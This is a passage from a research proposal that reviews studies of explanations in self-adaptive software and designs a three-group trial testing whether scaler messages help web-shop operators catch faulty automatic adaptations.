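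Their example also shows that what counts as a fault can depend on people's priorities. When requests rose, the software shut down two servers and cut the optional content, giving up revenue to keep users satisfied and costs low. Metzger and colleagues point out that an engineer might accept this strategy or consider it a bug.

*Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) presents the results of a better-controlled study by a Carnegie Mellon group that works on self-adaptive systems, although the software tested was a robot's route planner. Participants received a set of priorities for travel time, safety and intrusiveness, and judged whether the robot's route was the best one for them. In half of the 48 scenarios it was not, because the robot's priorities differed from theirs. Everyone saw the route and its expected results. The 49 people in the explanation group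 also saw an alternative route and why the robot had rejected it, for example because the time saved was not worth the extra collisions.

The explanation group was 3.8 times as likely to be right as the 50 people without explanations (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). That figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is presumably an odds ratio, which would correspond to a rise from 50% correct to 79%, for example. People without explanations tended to agree with the robot even when its priorities differed from theirs.

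This result is encouraging, and it is evidence against the worry that explanations only persuade. But the explanation worked partly by supplying facts about another route that the control group did not have. Participants also had to judge every route, so the trial resembles the experiments with military planning aids more than it resembles supervision. The slides do not report d′ or c, so part of the gain could come from participants becoming less inclined to agree by default.

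### Calculating when an explanation is worth its delay

Other work from Carnegie Mellon treats explaining as an action that the software can choose to take. *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) describes each explanation by its content, its effect on the operator and its drawbacks, which are delay and the chance that the operator will make a bad judgement. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar model to a news website that may be under attack from a flood of fake requests. In both papers, the software weighs the possible outcomes by their probabilities and explains itself only if that improves the expected result. *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to industrial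 plants.

A much simpler calculation for the web shop shows what such a model needs to know. It is an illustration, not the researchers' own formula:

$$\text{gain from explaining} = p\,(h_1 - h_0)\,B \;-\; (1-p)\,(f_1 - f_0)\,K \;-\; D$$

Here *p* is the chance that an adaptation is faulty, and *B* is the harm that overriding a faulty adaptation prevents. *K* is the harm from overriding a sound adaptation, and *D* is the harm from waiting while the operator reads. The operator overrides a share *h* of faulty adaptations and a share *f* of sound ones. The subscript is 1 when the operator gets explanations and 0 otherwise.

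Suppose that 5% of adaptations are faulty, *B* is 900 dropped requests, *K* is 90 and *D* is 3. Without explanations, operators override 60% of faulty adaptations and 10% of sound ones. If explanations change these rates to 75% and 5%, explaining prevents about eight dropped requests per adaptation. If the rates become 45% and 5%, because operators have become more accepting, explaining adds about five and a half dropped requests per adaptation. The software's decision whether to explain therefore depends on whether explanations raise or lower *h*, the override rate for faulty adaptations, which an experiment would have to determine.

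The published models take such effects as inputs. The project report *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020) states that the decision whether to explain depends on "knowledge about a human operator's capability" and the cost of generating the explanation. The models can show which assumptions would make an explanation worthwhile, but not whether they are true of real operators.

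The same is true of an earlier model of when to involve a person at all. *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, studies software that collects data from devices at renewable energy plants. When the software runs short of processing capacity, it can add a computer automatically or ask a person to do it. The person is slower but uses the equipment better, because a person can move existing devices between computers and the automatic process can only attach new ones. The model, which contains no explanations, treats the situation as a game between the software, the person and the environment. It accounts for the person's opportunity, willingness and capability to do the job, which depend on factors such as training and fatigue.

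Parra-Ullauri and colleagues leave more of the choice to the operator. Their software saves a snapshot of itself whenever something relevant changes, and the operator can query this history. In the web shop, asking how long the reading had been 40% would expose the jammed sensor, but only an operator who already had doubts would ask. One expert on self-adaptive systems tried the approach on a network that mirrors data between servers, and successfully extracted explanations and steered the system. This shows that the approach can work, but a trial with one expert can't show that it helps operators in general.

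### Separating the reason from the alert

A message that gives no reason might still help the operator by telling them that something has changed. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) models notifications of this kind, which prepare a person for a task by improving their grasp of the context. An experiment that compares explanations with no message at all therefore can't separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the alert.

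The trial below therefore has three groups. All operators have the same main screen, with the number of servers running, the scaler's load reading and a log of changes. Page speed and order counts are one click away, which allows the program to log every check without an eye tracker. The groups differ in what else appears when the scaler removes two servers:

| Group | Message |
|---|---|
| Status only | None |
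| Notice | "Servers cut from six to four at 20:45 by the automatic scaler" |
| Explanation | "Servers cut from six to four because load is 40% (target 60%)" |

Both messages have 12 words and describe the same change. They appear in the same place with the same sound. Since everyone can see the load reading, the explanation adds only the fact that the scaler acted on it, and the target. The benefit of an explanation over silence then splits into two parts:

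$$\text{explanation} - \text{status only} = (\text{explanation} - \text{notice}) + (\text{notice} - \text{status only})$$

If 50% of the status-only group, 64% of the notice group and 66% of the explanation group catch the fault, a trial without the notice group would show a benefit of 16 percentage points, 14 of which come from the notice alone. A shop's owner could get nearly all the benefit from the notice, which needs no explanation software.

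The notice is an imperfect control. Its wording hardly changes, so operators may stop reading it sooner than they stop reading the explanation. It might also make some of them wonder why the scaler gives no reason, which could prompt extra checks. Comparing the notice group with the status-only group shows whether the notice changes how often operators check.

A message can also distract people from the change it announces. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, cite an experiment by Durlach in which people noticed 79% of changes on a military map, but only 37% when something distracting happened on the screen, such as a window closing. In the web-shop trial, each message should therefore appear three seconds after the server count changes.

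### Operators and training

The participants should be people who look after websites or similar services at work. In Metzger and colleagues' study, 82% of participants were students or researchers, and only 22 of the 54 answered all the questions checking that they understood the introduction. Those 22 scored 82% on the main tasks. Excluding participants after an experiment can unbalance the groups, so operators in this trial take the comprehension test before the computer assigns them to groups at random within bands of experience. Anyone who fails goes through the material again.

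Suppose that explanations raise the share of operators who catch the first fault from 50% to 70%. Detecting that rise would take roughly 140 people per group, or 420 across three groups. This estimate assumes that operators who catch the fault prevent about three-quarters of the preventable harm, and it allows for two main comparisons and some needless overrides. In Metzger and colleagues' study, 23 of the 77 returned questionnaires were incomplete. At that rate, about 600 people would have to start the trial for 420 to finish. A trial with that study's 54 participants would have 18 per group and could reliably detect only a rise from 50% to about 90%.

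Training takes 30 minutes. Operators learn the scaler's rule and practise every control, including restoring an overloaded shop by hand with the scaler switched off. They do not see the scaler fail, because the first failure they see should come during testing. Everyone hears the same statement that the scaler usually works well but the operator is responsible for the shop. They also learn how the owner values server time against dropped requests, so that nobody reverses a sound adaptation because their priorities differ from the owner's.

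Operators also need a reason to look away from the scaler. Participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments supervised an uninhabited aircraft and a ground vehicle while answering messages, some of which contained questions about the situation, such as whether enemy troops were in a certain area. In the web shop, the operators' other job is to answer customers. No customer should complain about slow pages before the experimenter has measured detection, because a complaint would prompt every operator to check.

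In a trial of this size, a participant who has finished can warn colleagues about the jammed sensor. To limit this, the experimenter should recruit from many companies, test everyone from the same company within a day or two, and reveal the faults only when the whole trial is over.

### Three sessions

| Session | Who takes part | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First failure, 60 minutes | All 420 | 12 sound adaptations, then the jammed sensor | Harm averted, needless overrides, detection, latency, diagnosis |
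| 2. Block of faults, 100 minutes | 50 from each group | 10 faulty and 40 sound adaptations in random order | d′ and c, latency for each kind of fault |
| 3. Freeze probes, about 60 minutes | The same 150 | Six freezes, then an announced fault | Situation awareness, ability to use the controls |

Before session 1 starts, the computer chooses the 150 operators who will return, so that their results cannot affect the choice. The whole trial takes about 1,000 hours of operators' time, which may be one reason nobody has run it.

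Session 1 follows the timetable of the failure-injection trial described earlier: the sensor jams at minute 40 and the faulty removal follows at minute 45. Latency is measured from minute 45 for every operator, because by then orders have been rising for several minutes while the reading has not changed. An operator who objects to the reading before minute 45 has a latency of zero. Detections count until minute 50. The session continues to minute 60 so that, if the scaler undoes a repair, the resulting harm is measured. Afterwards, each operator writes down what, if anything, went wrong.

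Session 2 uses the five faults in the earlier table, which range from bad sensing to a wrong goal. Each fault appears twice with different details. In the explanation group, one version comes with a plain message that repeats the software's error, and the other comes with a detailed message containing a fact that can reveal the error. For the jammed sensor, the detailed message adds "Reading last changed five minutes ago". Half of the operators get the plain version of each fault first.

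If the extra detail came only with faulty adaptations, operators would soon learn to object whenever they saw a longer message. Twenty of the 40 sound adaptations therefore also need detailed messages, such as "Reading last changed ten seconds ago". The notice group sees filler of the same length, such as "All times are in local time".

This block provides 500 faulty and 2,000 sound adaptations per group. The 95% margin of error on a difference in d′ would be about ±0.2 if every decision were independent, but it will be wider because each person makes 50 decisions. Session 1 has only one fault, the jammed sensor, so this block is the only test of whether explanations work better for some faults than for others.

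Session 3 comes last because its questions might teach operators what to check. Two freezes follow faulty removals, two follow sound removals that look the same, and two come at random times. Every freeze includes queries 3 and 5 from the earlier list, about how busy the servers really are and what load the scaler acted on, and the computer draws the other queries at random. By now the operators know that the scaler can fail, so their answers are more comparable to the detections in session 2 than to those in session 1. To measure the awareness of unsuspecting operators, the experimenter would have to recruit separate people and freeze the task at their first fault.

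Session 3 ends with the announced fault described earlier, to test whether operators can restore the shop once they know what is wrong.

### Which result counts most

The main outcome is the harm that operators avert in session 1, minus the harm caused by needless overrides. It comes first because an explanation that doesn't reduce customers' failed orders has not achieved its purpose, even if it improves every other measure. The experimenter also reports the two amounts separately.

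The measures ranked next are d′ from session 2, reported with c, and detection latency from both sessions. Diagnosis and situation awareness rank below these because they help explain a result but do not themselves prevent harm. The awareness result excludes queries that the message answers, such as query 5.

Operators rate their trust in the scaler after each session, but the trial does not use these ratings to judge the explanation. A rating in the middle of session 1 would better measure trust before the fault, but it could prompt operators to question the scaler minutes before the trial tests whether they do so unprompted.

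The main analysis compares the explanation group's average net score with the notice group's and with the status-only group's. Many operators will miss the fault and score zero or slightly less, so the scores will not follow a bell curve. The experimenter can get confidence intervals by bootstrapping, that is, repeatedly drawing new samples from the operators in each group and recalculating the difference. For d′ and c, the model described earlier needs a term for each kind of message. The latency analysis compares the average time that the fault went unnoticed in the first five minutes.

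Every operator who reaches minute 40 of session 1 counts in their assigned group, even if they never read a message. Operators who leave after that count as taking no further action. If many more operators drop out of one group than another before minute 40, the experimenter has to report it, because the messages may have caused them to leave.

### What to register in advance

The experimenter has a lot of freedom in this design, and many of the choices could make explanations look better or worse. A public registration before the first session should fix:

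- the exact wording and timing of every message, and how people who had never seen the shop did when they tried to answer the queries from the messages alone;
- which adaptations are faulty, and the best available response to each;
- the start of the latency clock and the time limit for detection;
- the period over which harm counts, and the exchange rate between server time and dropped requests;
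- the two main comparisons, how the analysis corrects for making both, and the number of people at which recruitment stops;
- who counts in the analysis and who does not;
- the smallest difference in each outcome that would matter in practice.

The last item is necessary because a statistically nonsignificant difference may still be large. If the smallest change in d′ that matters is 0.3, the experimenter can conclude that d′ is effectively unchanged only when the whole confidence interval for the change lies between −0.3 and 0.3. An estimate of 0.1 with an interval from −0.3 to 0.5 is inconclusive.

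The results would also supply the override rates that modelers such as Li and colleagues have to assume. Session 1 would give the rates for operators who have never seen the scaler fail, and session 2 for those who have. Different explanations might suit each group.

### How to read the results

The experimenter should also register in advance how to interpret the likely patterns of results, because it is easy to interpret almost any result favourably afterwards. The table compares the explanation group with the notice group unless otherwise stated.

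| Pattern | Most likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and c up, d′ flat | Operators became more accepting, not more discerning, and let more faults through | Rewrite or remove the explanation, however much people like it |
| c down, d′ flat | Operators object more readily to faulty and sound adaptations alike | Compare the harm averted with the cost of the extra overrides |
| d′ up with detailed messages only | The facts about the data helped, and the reasons alone did not | Show the age and source of each reading |
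| Explanation and notice equally good, both better than status only | The benefit came from the alert | Use the notice, which is cheaper |
| Answers about the scaler better, answers about the shop and detection flat | Operators learned what the message told them | Put page speed and order counts beside the message |
| Answers about the shop better, detection flat | Operators knew more but did not object | Look at their authority to override and their reluctance to use it |
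| Detection up, recovery flat | Operators noticed the fault but could not fix it in time | Check the announced fault in session 3, then improve the controls or the training |
| Detection down in session 1, d′ up in session 2 | The explanation reassured unsuspecting operators but helped suspicious ones | Keep it available on request, and test that version |
| Trust down, net score up | Operators learned when the scaler was wrong | Keep the explanation |
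| Harm averted up, net score down | Operators caught more faults but reversed too many sound adaptations | Recalculate with the shop's real fault rate before deciding |
| No clear differences, wide intervals | The trial was too small or too noisy to tell | Draw no conclusion about the explanation |
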